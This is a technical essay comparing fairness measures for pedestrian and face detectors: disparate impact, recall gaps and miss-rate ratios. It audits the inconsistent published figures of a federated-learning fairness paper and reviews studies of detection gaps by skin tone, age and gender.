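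| Highest recall | Lowest recall | Gap | Distance of DI from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

When a detector finds nearly everybody in its best-served group, the difference in recall adds almost no information beyond the ratio. The two measures diverge when recall is low, for example at night or with distant pedestrians.

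### Two detectors, two rankings

Suppose detector A finds 40% of one group and 30% of another, while detector B finds 95% and 80%. The difference in recall is 0.10 for A and 0.15 for B, so A is more even by that measure. But |1 − DI| is 0.25 for A and 0.16 for B, so B is more even by the ratio.

In general, if A has the smaller gap, it has the larger |1 − DI| whenever:

H of A / H of B < gap of A / gap of B

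In the example, A's gap is 67% of B's, but its highest recall is only 42% of B's, so the two measures rank A and B in opposite orders. If A had found 70% and 60%, its highest recall would have been 74% of B's, and A would have ranked as fairer on both measures. The rankings differ only when the levels of recall are very different or the gaps are nearly equal. With highest recalls of 0.90 and 0.95, the gaps would have to be within about 5% of each other. The measures will seldom rank two versions of a detector differently when both are tested on the same photographs, but they easily could when results in clear weather are compared with results in fog.

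The gap measures a difference in numbers of people. If 100 people from each group step into the road, A misses 10 more from the worse-off group than from the other, and B misses 15 more. |1 − DI| measures a relative difference. A person in the worse-off group is 25% less likely than a person in the better-off group to be found by A, and 16% less likely to be found by B. Neither measure reflects how high recall is. B finds 80% of the worse-off group and A finds only 30%, so that group is much safer with B despite B's larger gap.

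*Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023) gives a reason to prefer the ratio. If two models both do half as well for the worst-off group as for the best-off, the difference always makes the lower-scoring model look fairer. Recalls of 0.80 and 0.40 give a gap of 0.40, while recalls of 0.20 and 0.10 give a gap of 0.10, although DI is 0.5 in both cases. The paper's own measure adds a second term for the worst-off group's performance, because a ratio alone would rate those two models equally.

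### Finding people and missing them

As with hiring, the ratio changes if the auditor counts the people missed instead of the people found. Suppose a detector finds 99% of lighter-skinned pedestrians and 97% of darker-skinned ones. DI is 0.98, close to the ideal value of 1. But the detector misses 1% of the first group and 3% of the second, so a darker-skinned pedestrian is three times as likely to be missed. If 10,000 people from each group cross in front of cars that use the detector, it misses 100 lighter-skinned pedestrians and 300 darker-skinned ones.

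The miss-rate ratio can also be calculated from the gap:

miss-rate ratio = (1 − L)/(1 − H) = 1 + gap/(1 − H)

Here the divisor is the best-served group's miss rate instead of its recall. As detectors improve, that miss rate approaches zero, so a tiny gap can produce a huge ratio. The table adds this ratio for the two earlier detectors and calls the new one C:

| Detector | Recalls | Gap | Distance of DI from 1 | Miss-rate ratio |
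|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 and 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.95 and 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 4.0 |
| C | 0.99 and 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 3.0 |

Detector A is the least even of the three by DI and the most even by the miss-rate ratio.

Real systems show the same conflict. *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2026) compares published recalls for five face-recognition systems. The first recognised 76.7% of white women and 86.2% of white men, and had the largest gap of the five, at 9.6 points, but the smallest miss-rate ratio, at 1.7. The fifth recognised 95.8% and 98.8%, and had the smallest gap, at 3.0 points, but the largest miss-rate ratio, at 3.5. DI ranks the five systems in the same order as the gap does, so an auditor who reported only DI and the gap would have seen no disagreement.

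Ivrissimtzis and colleagues object that the miss-rate ratio is unstable when both miss rates are close to zero. For example, if a detector misses one person in 1,000 from one group and three in 1,000 from another, a single extra miss in the first group halves the ratio from 3 to 1.5. They propose measuring bias by the number of people an auditor would have to test to detect the difference statistically. A smaller number means a more biased system. Their formula gives about 390 people per group for detector A and 76 for detector B, so B is more biased by this measure. The result depends on the choice of statistical test, and they worked out the formula only for two groups.

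*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) keeps the ratio but sets a floor under the lower error rate. With a floor of 1%, miss rates of 0.1% and 0.3% give a ratio of 0.3 instead of 3, so the difference no longer looks large. Miss rates of 0.1% and 5% still give a ratio of 5. It is hard to decide which error rates are negligible. Over a million encounters with each group, miss rates of 0.1% and 0.3% mean 1,000 and 3,000 missed pedestrians.

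### The same dispute in public health

Epidemiologists have long disagreed about whether to measure health inequalities with ratios or differences. In *Misreading Racial Disparities*, Elwert gives the example of infant deaths in the United States. In 1983, the death rate per 1,000 births was 19.2 for Black infants and 9.7 for white infants. By 1997 the rates had fallen to 14.2 and 6.0. The difference shrank from 9.5 deaths to 8.2, but the ratio rose from 1.98 to 2.37.

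The choice between a ratio and a difference has affected conclusions about policy. *Use of relative and absolute effect measures in reporting health inequalities* (King, Harper and Young, 2012) describes studies of the combination drugs that sharply reduced deaths from HIV. Deaths fell in every group, but by a smaller percentage in some disadvantaged groups, which had started with very high death rates. Researchers who used ratios concluded that the drugs had widened inequality, while those who used differences concluded that the drugs had narrowed it.

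Supporters of ratios point out that ratios have no units, so researchers can compare them across diseases and countries. King and colleagues also report an argument that ratios are the stricter test of progress. When death rates are falling, a shrinking ratio guarantees a shrinking difference, but a difference can shrink while the ratio grows. Than makes the same point about error rates: a general improvement can reduce the difference and hide that one group benefited proportionally less. In Elwert's example, the white death rate fell by 38% and the Black rate by 26%.

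Critics reply that a ratio leaves out how common the outcome is. An auditor who sees only a miss-rate ratio of 3 can't tell whether the detector misses 3% of the worse-off group or 60%. King and colleagues warn that relying on ratios alone can exaggerate inequality in rare diseases. They reviewed 344 articles on health inequalities published in 2009 and found that 75% gave only relative measures, while 7% gave both relative and absolute measures. Of those with only relative measures, 46% did not include the underlying rates, so readers could not work out the absolute differences.

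Scanlan (2014), a lawyer, argues in *Race and Mortality Revisited* that ratios tend to change whenever an outcome becomes rarer, even if the forces that disadvantage one group stay the same. In one example, 20% of an advantaged group and 37% of a disadvantaged group fail a test. If the examiners lower the pass mark until only 5% of the first group fail, about 13% of the second group will fail, even though nobody's ability has changed. The ratio of failure rates rises from 1.85 to 2.60, while the ratio of pass rates falls from 1.27 to 1.09.

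The pass mark corresponds to a detector's confidence threshold. Lowering the threshold may therefore bring DI closer to 1 while raising the miss-rate ratio, without making the detector better at recognising either group. *Risk ratios and Scanlan's HRX* (2017) proves that this happens if the two groups' scores follow bell curves with different averages and the same spread. The pattern can fail if the spreads differ, so an auditor has to check it for each detector.

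Between 1990 and 1998, the share of white American women over 40 who had mammograms rose from 52.7% to 68.0%, and the share of Hispanic women rose from 45.2% to 60.2%. The ratio between the two groups' rates of having a mammogram shrank, but the ratio between their rates of not having one grew. Government statisticians recommended always comparing rates of the unfavourable outcome, for consistency. Scanlan objects that the same forces cause both ratios, so a convention can't show whether those forces have become stronger or weaker.

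*Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities* (Houweling, Kunst and colleagues, 2007) tested such claims on data from 43 low- and middle-income countries. Ratios and differences between rich and poor both varied with the overall level of an outcome, so switching to differences does not avoid the problem. But the pattern was not as close to inevitable as Scanlan's account suggests. For example, Kazakhstan had fairly low child mortality and almost no difference between rich and poor. The paper concludes that both measures are useful if researchers take the overall level into account.

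When overall recall is high, two groups of similar size can't differ much in recall. If a detector has an overall recall of 0.90 on two groups of equal size, the most uneven result possible is 1.00 for one and 0.80 for the other. The gap can't exceed 0.20 and DI can't be below 0.8, so the detector automatically meets the four-fifths threshold. This limit disappears when one group is small, because that group then hardly affects overall recall.

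### Levelling down

Both measures improve if a detector gets worse for the group it detects better, which is called levelling down. Suppose a detector finds 90% of lighter-skinned and 72% of darker-skinned pedestrians, and a developer's change lowers the first figure to 75% without affecting the second. The difference in recall falls from 0.18 to 0.03, and |1 − DI| falls from 0.20 to 0.04. The detector now misses 15 more of every 100 lighter-skinned pedestrians and finds darker-skinned pedestrians no more often than before.

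The measures react differently when both groups lose:

| Change to the detector | Recalls | Gap | Distance of DI from 1 | Miss-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 and 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Only the better-off group loses | 0.75 and 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 1.1 |
| Both groups lose half their recall | 0.45 and 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 1.2 |
| Both groups lose 10 points | 0.80 and 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 1.9 |

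The miss-rate ratio improves in all three cases, which is a serious weakness in a measure that otherwise highlights the harm to the worse-off group. The gap improves in two of them. |1 − DI| improves only when the better-off group loses a larger share of its recall than the other group does. This is an advantage of DI over the gap, but |1 − DI| still improves in the simplest case, where only the better-off group loses recall.

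A training method that penalises differences between groups can unintentionally make a detector worse. The software can reduce the penalty by doing worse on the group it handles well, which may be easier than doing better on the other. *FAIR-SIGHT* (2025) compares ways of making object detectors fairer, including one called AdvDebias. With one of the underlying networks, AdvDebias reduced the gap in average precision between the groups from 0.071 to 0.065, but average precision fell from 0.532 to 0.510 for the protected group and from 0.603 to 0.575 for the other. The ratio between the groups also improved slightly, from 0.882 to 0.887, although the detector had become worse for both. The method that the paper proposes raised average precision for both groups with the same network, so narrowing the gap doesn't have to make detection worse.

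This has also happened in a deployed system. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined the system Meta uses to comply with a discrimination settlement. The system reduced the group differences measured under the settlement, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities, which the settlement did not prohibit.

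A simple safeguard is to compare performance before and after the change. *FYC* (2026), a paper on detecting deepfakes, checks whether overall accuracy has fallen, but this can miss a loss in one group if another group's gain offsets it. *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (2026) reports the recall of the worst-off group, which a developer can't raise by harming the others. It also ranks the groups from worst to best and counts how many consecutive groups have improved, starting with the worst. For a pedestrian detector, an auditor can publish every group's recall before and after the change. In the first example, the unchanged 72% would show that the smaller gap had helped nobody.

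### Averaging the two measures

Wasif and colleagues test their detectors in simulated cloud, rain and fog, and combine |1 − DI| and the gap into one "fairness score" by averaging them. But both terms contain the same gap, so the average is:

score = gap × (1 + 1/H)/2

When the highest recall is 0.95, the average is 1.03 times the gap. When the highest recall is 0.20, the average is three times the gap, and |1 − DI| accounts for five-sixths of that average. The average therefore counts the same gap twice, with a weight that changes with the detector's recall. If DI came from selection rates, as it does in classification, the two terms would at least contain different information.

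The changing weight matters most in bad weather, when recall falls. Suppose fog halves both groups' recall, from 0.90 and 0.72 to 0.45 and 0.36. |1 − DI| stays at 0.20, but the gap falls from 0.18 to 0.09. The score therefore improves from 0.19 to 0.145, even though the detector misses many more people from both groups.

Averaging the two measures also loses information. If an auditor reports them separately, readers can divide the gap by |1 − DI| to get the highest recall, then subtract the gap from that to get the lowest. They can't do this with the average alone, because an average of 0.50 could describe a detector that finds everyone in one group and half of another, or one that finds 20% of the first group and about 3% of the second. An auditor with room for only two numbers should publish the highest and lowest recall, because readers can calculate DI, the gap and the miss-rate ratio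 from them.

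## A federated-learning study in which the measures rank detectors differently

Wasif and colleagues average |1 − DI| and the true-positive-rate (TPR) gap into one score, but they also report the two measures separately for eight ways of training the same detector. Their own method, RESFL, has a smaller TPR gap than the plain baseline but a larger |1 − DI|. They first posted the paper in March 2025, and a revised version appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The revised version defines both measures in terms of recall, so |1 − DI| must equal the TPR gap divided by the highest group recall. Many of the published values, including the baseline's, don't satisfy this equation.

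### How RESFL combines its clients

In federated learning, several participants (the clients) each train a copy of a shared model on their own data and send a central server only the resulting changes to the model. The server combines these changes into a new shared model and sends it back for the next round.

FedAvg, the standard method and the baseline here, averages the clients' changes, with weights that depend only on how much data each client has. RESFL instead gives more weight to clients whose detector is about equally sure of itself for every skin tone. To measure this, the detector outputs an amount of "evidence" for each detection instead of just a probability, and its uncertainty is one divided by the evidence. Each client averages the evidence for every tone group, on photographs it has kept out of training, and calculates:

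disparity = (highest group uncertainty − lowest group uncertainty) / average group uncertainty

When the detector finds none of a group's members in a photograph, that photograph counts as zero evidence, so misses also raise the group's uncertainty. The server then gives each client a weight proportional to exp(−2 × disparity).

Suppose there are two clients and two tone groups. The first client has average evidence of 10 and 8 for the groups, so its uncertainties are 0.1 and 0.125 and its disparity is 0.22. The second has 10 and 5, so its uncertainties are 0.1 and 0.2 and its disparity is 0.67. The first client gets 71% of the weight and the second 29%.

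The disparity measures confidence rather than recall, but Wasif and colleagues report that its correlation with both |1 − DI| and the gap is above 0.9. RESFL also trains the detector so that its internal features don't reveal people's skin tone, as a defence against privacy attacks.

### The photographs and the simulated streets

Wasif and colleagues trained YOLOv8, an older YOLO detector, for 100 rounds with four clients, each holding 8,000 of FACET's 32,000 photographs. They averaged the annotators' skin-tone labels for each person and rounded the result to one of the ten steps of the Monk scale, so each person belongs to exactly one group. A person counts as found if the detector draws a matching "person" box with a confidence of at least 0.25 and an IoU of at least 0.5. Both measures compare the best and worst of the ten groups. Each published figure is the mean of three training runs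 with different random seeds.

They also tested five of the methods in the CARLA simulator, after further training on 6,000 clear-weather frames. The 7,800 test frames show three towns in 13 weather conditions: clear, plus four strengths each of cloud, rain and fog. Each skin tone has 60 frames per condition. The team assigned a skin tone to each of the simulator's pedestrian figures by eye.

### Two rankings of eight methods

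The other methods are also meant to protect privacy, reduce differences between groups, or both. FedAvg-DP adds random noise during training so that the model reveals less about any one photograph. PUFFLE adds noise and a penalty for representing the groups differently, and PFU-FL uses a similar penalty. One version of PrivFairFL makes adjustments before the clients send their changes, and the other makes them afterwards on the server. FairFed changes the clients' weights, but this implementation gives more weight to clients with larger differences between groups, whereas RESFL gives them less.

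These are the results on FACET. The last column divides the gap by |1 − DI|, which should give the highest group recall.

| Method | mAP | Distance of DI from 1 | TPR gap | Implied highest recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.638 | 0.2159 | 0.2362 | 1.09 |
| FedAvg-DP | 0.461 | 0.3945 | 0.2879 | 0.73 |
| FairFed | 0.701 | 0.2496 | 0.2562 | 1.03 |
| PrivFairFL-Pre | 0.615 | 0.2504 | 0.2659 | 1.06 |
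| PrivFairFL-Post | 0.612 | 0.2718 | 0.2505 | 0.92 |
| PUFFLE | 0.419 | 0.3721 | 0.2976 | 0.80 |
| PFU-FL | 0.395 | 0.3356 | 0.3446 | 1.03 |
| RESFL | 0.665 | 0.2287 | 0.1959 | 0.86 |

RESFL is the most even method by the gap, with FedAvg second, but the two swap places by |1 − DI|. RESFL's gap is 17% smaller than FedAvg's, the improvement reported in the abstract, but its |1 − DI| is 6% larger. That increase is about two standard deviations across the three runs, while the decrease in the gap is about six. The two measures rank six of the 28 pairs of methods in opposite orders.

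In the first version of the paper, Wasif and colleagues wrote that RESFL had the lowest disparities on both measures, although in their table FedAvg had the lower |1 − DI|. The revised version omits that sentence. On their project page, they still write that RESFL is best or joint-best on five of seven metrics. In the table it is best on three, which are the gap and the two measures of resistance to privacy attacks.

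### A recall above 100%

If FedAvg's two figures come from the recalls that the revised paper describes, they imply that it found 109% of the people in its best-served group, so they can't both be right. The figures for FairFed, PrivFairFL-Pre and PFU-FL also imply a recall above 100%.

The problem is more common in the ablation table, where Wasif and colleagues vary the strength of RESFL's fairness and privacy terms. Six of its eight rows imply a highest recall above 1. In the worst row, |1 − DI| is 0.2653 and the gap is 0.3459, which implies a recall of 1.30. The table also lists one setting, 0.1 for fairness and 1 for privacy, twice, with a gap of 0.2626 in one row and 0.4146 in the other. It lists RESFL's main result under a fairness strength of 0.1 and a privacy strength of 0.01, but the description of the experiment reverses these two values.

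Averaging over the three runs can't cause the problem, because the gap is at most |1 − DI| in each run, so the mean gap is at most the mean of |1 − DI|. Dividing the highest recall by the lowest can't explain it either, because that makes |1 − DI| larger.

Several other calculations could produce figures like these:

- A different favourable outcome. The main text of the revised paper speaks only of "favorable outcome rates", and the definition by recall is in an appendix. If DI counted looser matches than the gap, a detector might have recalls of 0.95 and 0.71 for the gap and rates of 0.97 and 0.76 for DI. The gap would be 0.24 and |1 − DI| 0.22, close to FedAvg's figures.
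- Different groups. In the first version, Wasif and colleagues define both measures for two groups without naming them. If DI compared a fixed pair of tones while the gap used the best and worst of all ten, |1 − DI| could be the smaller figure.
- A different order of averaging. Suppose the best group has a recall of 0.95 in two runs, while two other groups have 0.70 and 0.80 in the first run and 0.80 and 0.70 in the second. The gap is 0.25 in each run. But if an analyst averages each group's recall over the runs before calculating DI, both of the other groups have 0.75, and |1 − DI| is 0.21.

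Differences between the paper's two versions make it harder to choose between these explanations. The FACET figures for every method except FedAvg-DP are the same in both to four decimal places, although in the first version the server weighted RESFL's clients by 1/(1 + disparity) instead of the exponential formula. The simulated test set also grew from 2,600 frames to 7,800, but RESFL's mAP stayed at 0.4621 in clear weather and 0.3851 in the heaviest cloud. The revised description may therefore not match exactly how the team produced the numbers. Wasif and colleagues write that their code and trained models are public, so other researchers could calculate the recall of each tone group to find out which explanation is right.

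### What is left of the comparison

If both of RESFL's figures are right, its comparison with FedAvg depends on which of FedAvg's figures is wrong. If FedAvg's gap of 0.2362 is correct, its |1 − DI| must be at least 0.2362, which is higher than RESFL's 0.2287. RESFL is then better on both measures, and the disagreement disappears.

If FedAvg's |1 − DI| of 0.2159 is correct, its gap is at most 0.2159, and RESFL narrows that gap by at most 9%, not 17%. If FedAvg's highest recall was also below 0.91, RESFL doesn't narrow the gap at all.

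A smaller disagreement in the table does pass the check. FedAvg-DP is slightly more even by the gap, at 0.288 against 0.298 for PUFFLE, but PUFFLE is more even by |1 − DI|, at 0.372 against 0.395. The implied recalls for the best-served and worst-served groups are 0.73 and 0.44 under FedAvg-DP, and 0.80 and 0.50 under PUFFLE. PUFFLE therefore has higher recall for both its best-served and its worst-served group, yet FedAvg-DP still has the smaller gap. The gaps differ by only about the standard deviation across runs, so another three runs could reverse their order.

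### The averaged score

The averaged fairness score is 0.2123 for RESFL and 0.2261 for FedAvg. That looks like a 6% improvement, but the average doesn't show that one of its two components got worse.

For several further experiments, Wasif and colleagues report only this average. In one, they gave the four clients very different mixtures of skin tones, with a single tone making up from about 2% to 26% of a client's data. RESFL scored 0.2387 and FedAvg 0.3892, and RESFL also had the higher mAP, at 0.538 against 0.484. This setting is more convincing for the method, because the server's choice of which client to trust can matter a lot when the clients differ. But readers can't check the figures against each other without the two components.

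In the main experiment, the clients had nearly the same mixture of tones, so their disparities should have been similar and their weights almost equal. Yet the weighting appears to account for all of RESFL's advantage, since with equal weights RESFL's score was 0.252, worse than FedAvg's.

In tests of FedAvg-DP with different amounts of noise, mAP fell from 0.512 with the least noise to 0.393 with the most, while the fairness score improved from 0.362 to 0.329.

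### Fog

Fog reduces recall more than cloud or rain, so it should separate the two measures most clearly. These are the results in clear weather and in the densest fog:

| Method | mAP, clear | Distance of DI from 1, clear | Gap, clear | mAP, fog | Distance of DI from 1, fog | Gap, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.40 | 0.236 | 0.245 | 0.00 | 0.520 | 0.536 |
| FedAvg-DP | 0.26 | 0.366 | 0.390 | 0.00 | 0.696 | 0.739 |
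| FairFed | 0.50 | 0.276 | 0.259 | 0.08 | 0.580 | 0.490 |
| PUFFLE | 0.35 | 0.302 | 0.388 | 0.01 | 0.625 | 0.721 |
| RESFL | 0.46 | 0.233 | 0.243 | 0.17 | 0.485 | 0.515 |

In clear weather, RESFL and FedAvg are nearly tied on both measures, so RESFL has almost none of the advantage it had on photographs. In the densest fog, RESFL is the most even detector by |1 − DI|, but FairFed is the most even by the equality-of-opportunity gap. The measures disagree in the same way at 75% fog.

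Most of these figures also fail the check. FairFed's figures pass in all 13 simulated conditions, RESFL's in four, FedAvg's in one, and the other two methods' in none. If the gaps are right, the two measures can still rank FairFed and RESFL differently in the densest fog, but only if RESFL found at least 89% of the people in its best-served skin-tone group. That seems unlikely for a detector with an mAP of 0.17.

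The figures for the weakest detectors are also hard to reconcile with their mAP. A recall gap between groups can't be larger than the highest group's recall, so in the densest fog FedAvg-DP must have found at least 74% of the people in one tone group, yet its mAP there was 0.0000. Both can be true only if almost every box it drew was a false positive, in which case the detector was unusable, whatever its fairness scores.

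### Training on a test set

Gustafson and colleagues released FACET for evaluation only. Under their terms, training on its annotations is "strictly prohibited", but Wasif and colleagues trained on its boxes and skin-tone labels.

Apart from the question of permission, FACET is poorly suited to training a pedestrian detector. It has no boxes for bystanders who fit none of its 52 descriptions, so a detector trained on it learns to treat them as background. RESFL's results also can't be compared directly with those of detectors that never trained on FACET. Gustafson and colleagues tested a standard detector that found between 96.5% and 98.4% of the people in each tone group at the same IoU, a gap of about 2 points, compared with 20 for RESFL. Part of the difference may be because they counted every predicted box, however low its confidence.

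The group sizes are also a problem. Wasif and colleagues state that each of the ten tone groups has roughly 4,000 to 6,000 people. FACET's annotators chose tone 4 for about 27,000 people, tone 9 for about 3,000 and tone 10 for about 1,000. A person's average can round to 10 only if at least one annotator chose 10, so the tone 10 group can have at most about 1,000 people.

Averaging further shrinks the groups at both ends of the scale. Since each annotator chose at least two neighbouring tones, the lowest possible average is 1.5, which by the usual convention rounds to 2, so the group for tone 1 would be empty. The highest possible average is 9.5, so the group for tone 10 would contain only people for whom every annotator chose exactly 9 and 10. In the first version of the paper, Wasif and colleagues described tones 1, 9 and 10 as rare.

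Small groups can strongly affect both measures, which depend only on the groups with the highest and lowest recall. Wasif and colleagues say they used separate test images, but they don't say how many, and the four clients' shares already add up to all 32,000 photographs. If the test set were a tenth of FACET, tone 10 would have at most about 100 people, and each person missed would lower that group's recall by at least one percentage point.

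## Recall gaps found in person and face detectors

Nine studies published between 2019 and 2026 compare how well person or face detectors work for different groups, and none reports a disparate impact ratio (DI). Some report the difference in recall or miss rate, which is the true-positive-rate (TPR) gap, while others report a standard deviation or a difference in average precision. Readers can calculate DI and the miss-rate ratio from the studies that also publish each group's rate. The largest and most consistent gap is between children and adults. The gaps by skin tone are smaller, and some reverse between studies.

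### Skin tone

In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) looked for a detection gap between lighter-skinned pedestrians (Fitzpatrick types I to III) and darker-skinned pedestrians (types IV to VI) in BDD100K, a set of street images from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. Annotators often disagreed about small figures, so the team kept only people whose boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels. This left 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people in the test images.

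The eight detectors tested were all trained on COCO photographs and were versions of Faster R-CNN or Mask R-CNN, two closely related designs. At an IoU of 0.5, average precision was 92.0% for lighter-skinned and 91.4% for darker-skinned pedestrians, and two of the eight detectors did better on the darker-skinned group. At an IoU of 0.75, the averages were 67.1% and 55.9%, and all eight did worse on the darker-skinned group. The detectors therefore seem to have found both groups about equally often but drawn less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people. Average precision also depends on false boxes, so these figures aren't enough to calculate a TPR gap or a DI.

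The team tested whether the difference arose because darker-skinned people were more often partly hidden in crowds. When it removed everyone who was partly hidden, the difference at an IoU of 0.75 grew slightly, from 11.2 to 12.5 points. The team also tested whether darker-skinned people appearing more often in dark scenes could explain the difference, using a Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K itself. By day the difference was 5.5 points, close to the 6.3 points for all images. At night this detector did better on darker-skinned people, though the night images contained only 15 of them.

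*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) misreports that result as a precision 2.8% lower for darker-skinned people "in low-light conditions". The 2.8-point difference is over all times of day.

Chance could explain much of the gap Wilson and colleagues found. They estimate that a detector's average precision for the darker-skinned group could be off by 17 points, and that confirming a true difference of 5 points would take about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned pedestrians. They point out that the gap also appeared in the larger training set and for many detectors. But the agreement among the eight detectors is weaker evidence than it seems, because all eight were tested on the same 100 people.

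Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight detectors on the 3,513 pedestrians in BDD100K's training images whose skin tone Wilson's annotators had labelled. On average, the detectors missed 30.15% of lighter-skinned and 29.71% of darker-skinned people, a difference of 0.44 percentage points. This is consistent with the earlier paper, because Li and colleagues counted a person as found at an IoU above 0.5, and Wilson's team had also seen hardly any difference at that level.

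Their average also hides differences between detectors. Three of the four general-purpose detectors missed a significantly larger share of lighter-skinned people than of darker-skinned people. RetinaNet, for example, missed 8.3% of lighter-skinned people and 4.4% of darker-skinned people. The four pedestrian-specific detectors missed more than 40% of both groups, and three of them did slightly worse on darker-skinned people, though not significantly.

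In a larger test, on FACET, Gustafson and colleagues found that a Faster R-CNN detected 98.4% of the people with the lightest tone and 96.5% of those with the darkest, at an IoU of 0.5. Recall was almost flat from tone 1 to tone 8 and fell only for tones 9 and 10. At an IoU of 0.75, recall declined along most of the scale, from 85.0% to 80.4%. DETR, a later design, found more people of every tone and had smaller gaps, of 0.8 points at an IoU of 0.5 and 3.2 points at 0.75. As with BDD100K, the gap was larger when the boxes had to be tight.

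FACET also compares people with the same type of hair, using skin tones 1 to 3 as the lighter group and 8 to 10 as the darker group. Among people with dreadlocks, the Faster R-CNN found 98% of both groups at an IoU of 0.5, but 94.8% of the lighter-skinned group and 85.7% of the darker-skinned group at 0.75. Among bald people, the figures at 0.75 were 87.8% and 77.5%. Among people with straight hair, the detector did slightly better on the darker-skinned group. FACET contains only 296 people with dreadlocks, so a few dozen boxes could change the dreadlocks comparison considerably.

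Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, reached a different conclusion with YOLO11, a more recent detector. They wanted to use it to find people in hundreds of millions of web images, so they first checked it for bias on FACET and on Phase, a set of 35,339 labelled people. On Phase, average recall ranged only from about 0.82 to 0.83 across gender and ethnic groups and was highest for people labelled White. On FACET, recall was higher for darker skin tones than for lighter ones, the reverse of the Faster R-CNN result on the same photographs.

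They conclude that YOLO11 has no significant bias, and that the small differences come from the photographs, since the trends on the two sets go in opposite directions. This is reasonable for gaps of about one point, but they describe no statistical test and show the group recalls only in a chart. YOLO11 found 98% of the people in Phase at an IoU of 0.5, so even a one-point gap in recall could mean a sizeable ratio between the groups' miss rates.

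Their FACET results also show a larger difference that a comparison by skin tone can't capture. Recall was about 3 points lower when they grouped people by gender than by skin tone. They attribute this to the people with no skin-tone label, who appear to be harder to detect and are left out of every comparison between tones.

### Children and older people

The evidence about children is much more consistent. Brandão (2019) labelled the people in the test images of the INRIA Person Dataset, a collection of urban photographs, as children or adults and as male or female for *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, then compared miss rates using published results from 33 detection methods. Children had a higher miss rate than adults with 27 of the methods, including the 24 most accurate.

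The paper gives the average difference as "0.04 percentage points", but this must be a proportion (4 percentage points), because the average miss-rate ratio is 1.3. For the 24 best methods, the difference was 7 points and the ratio was 1.4. A detector with exactly those figures would miss 17.5% of adults and 24.5% of children, so its DI would be 0.92.

Only about 40 of the 589 people in the test images were children. Brandão's significance test (p = 0.043) compares miss rates across methods, so it shows that the methods tend to do worse on these children, but not how they would do on other children.

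The most accurate method, PCN, missed children 1.83 times as often as adults. It still found more children than the next-best method, and Brandão concludes that a car company could reasonably choose it despite the larger disparity.

Li and colleagues used a much larger sample, labelling 19,524 adults and 591 children in BDD100K and two sets of European street images, CityPersons and EuroCity Persons. Everyone was at least 50 pixels tall and at most slightly hidden. Two annotators labelled each person independently and agreed closely. On average, the eight detectors missed 43.89% of the children and 23.75% of the adults.

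The paper describes the miss rate for children as 20.14% higher than for adults, but this is a difference in percentage points. In relative terms, the children's miss rate was 85% higher. The paper's gender gap of 1.19 is also in percentage points. All eight detectors had significantly higher miss rates for children, and the difference was significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and image set. Children's smaller boxes probably explain part of it.

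FACET can't confirm this, because its youngest group includes everyone who looks under 25. The Faster R-CNN found 98.3% of that group, 98.0% of people who looked between 25 and 65, and 98.5% of those who looked older. An auditor who relied on these age groups could easily miss that a detector fails to find small children.

Age made more difference when a model also had to recognise what people were doing. Gustafson and colleagues tested whether the open-vocabulary detector Detic could find each person and label them correctly using FACET's 52 descriptions. At an IoU of 0.5, it found 55.3% of younger backpackers and 35.3% of older ones, but only 26.7% of younger trumpeters and 45.5% of older ones. The team chose these examples because the gaps were large. Averaged over all the descriptions, Detic found 74.1% of younger, 74.4% of middle-aged and 76.4% of older people. The gaps were typically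 larger at an IoU of 0.5 than at 0.75, which suggests that Detic had more trouble with the labels than with the position of the boxes.

The vision-language model OFA was also tested on finding the region of a picture that a word such as "gardener" describes. It returns a single box. OFA found 32.6% of the younger gardeners and 58.1% of the older ones, but across all descriptions it found a slightly higher share of younger people (28.5%) than older people (26.2%).

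### Women and men on the street

The differences between women and men are small by comparison. The eight detectors that Li and colleagues tested missed 21.52% of women and 20.32% of men, a difference that is not significant. The gap widened at night, when they missed 36.57% of women and 33.20% of men, and six of the eight missed women significantly more often. In Brandão's data, 24 of the 33 methods missed women more often than men, but the average difference was about 1 percentage point and not significant.

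Gustafson and colleagues found practically equal recall at an IoU of 0.5, with 97.8% for people who looked more stereotypically male and 97.9% for people who looked more stereotypically female. At an IoU of 0.75, recall was 83.1% for the first group and 80.7% for the second. Girrbach and colleagues found that YOLO11 did better on men in the Phase dataset and on women in FACET.

Posture can affect miss rates more than gender does. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from European cities, without labelling any demographic groups. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed people standing with their legs together 6.8 points more often than people with bent or parted legs. Given how common each posture was, the miss rates were about 27% and 20%. The detectors also missed people seen from the side 6.3 points more often than people seen from behind,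 which is relevant to safety because people crossing the road in front of a car are usually side-on to it.

### Faces

Several studies have found that face detectors perform worse on men's faces. Mittal, Thakral and colleagues (2022), in *Are Face Detection Models Biased?*, built F2LA, a set of 1,200 photographs from the web, and tested four existing detectors on 200 of them, which contained 288 faces. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, every detector found a larger share of women's faces than men's. MTCNN, an early neural-network detector, found 85.5% of women's faces and 72.8% of men's.

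Their paper gives MTCNN's "disparity" as 6.34, the standard deviation of the two rates, which is half the 12.7-point gap between them. For skin tone, it reports a standard deviation of 8.44 points for MTCNN across six Fitzpatrick types at an IoU of 0.6, so the gap between the best and worst types must have been at least 16.9 points.

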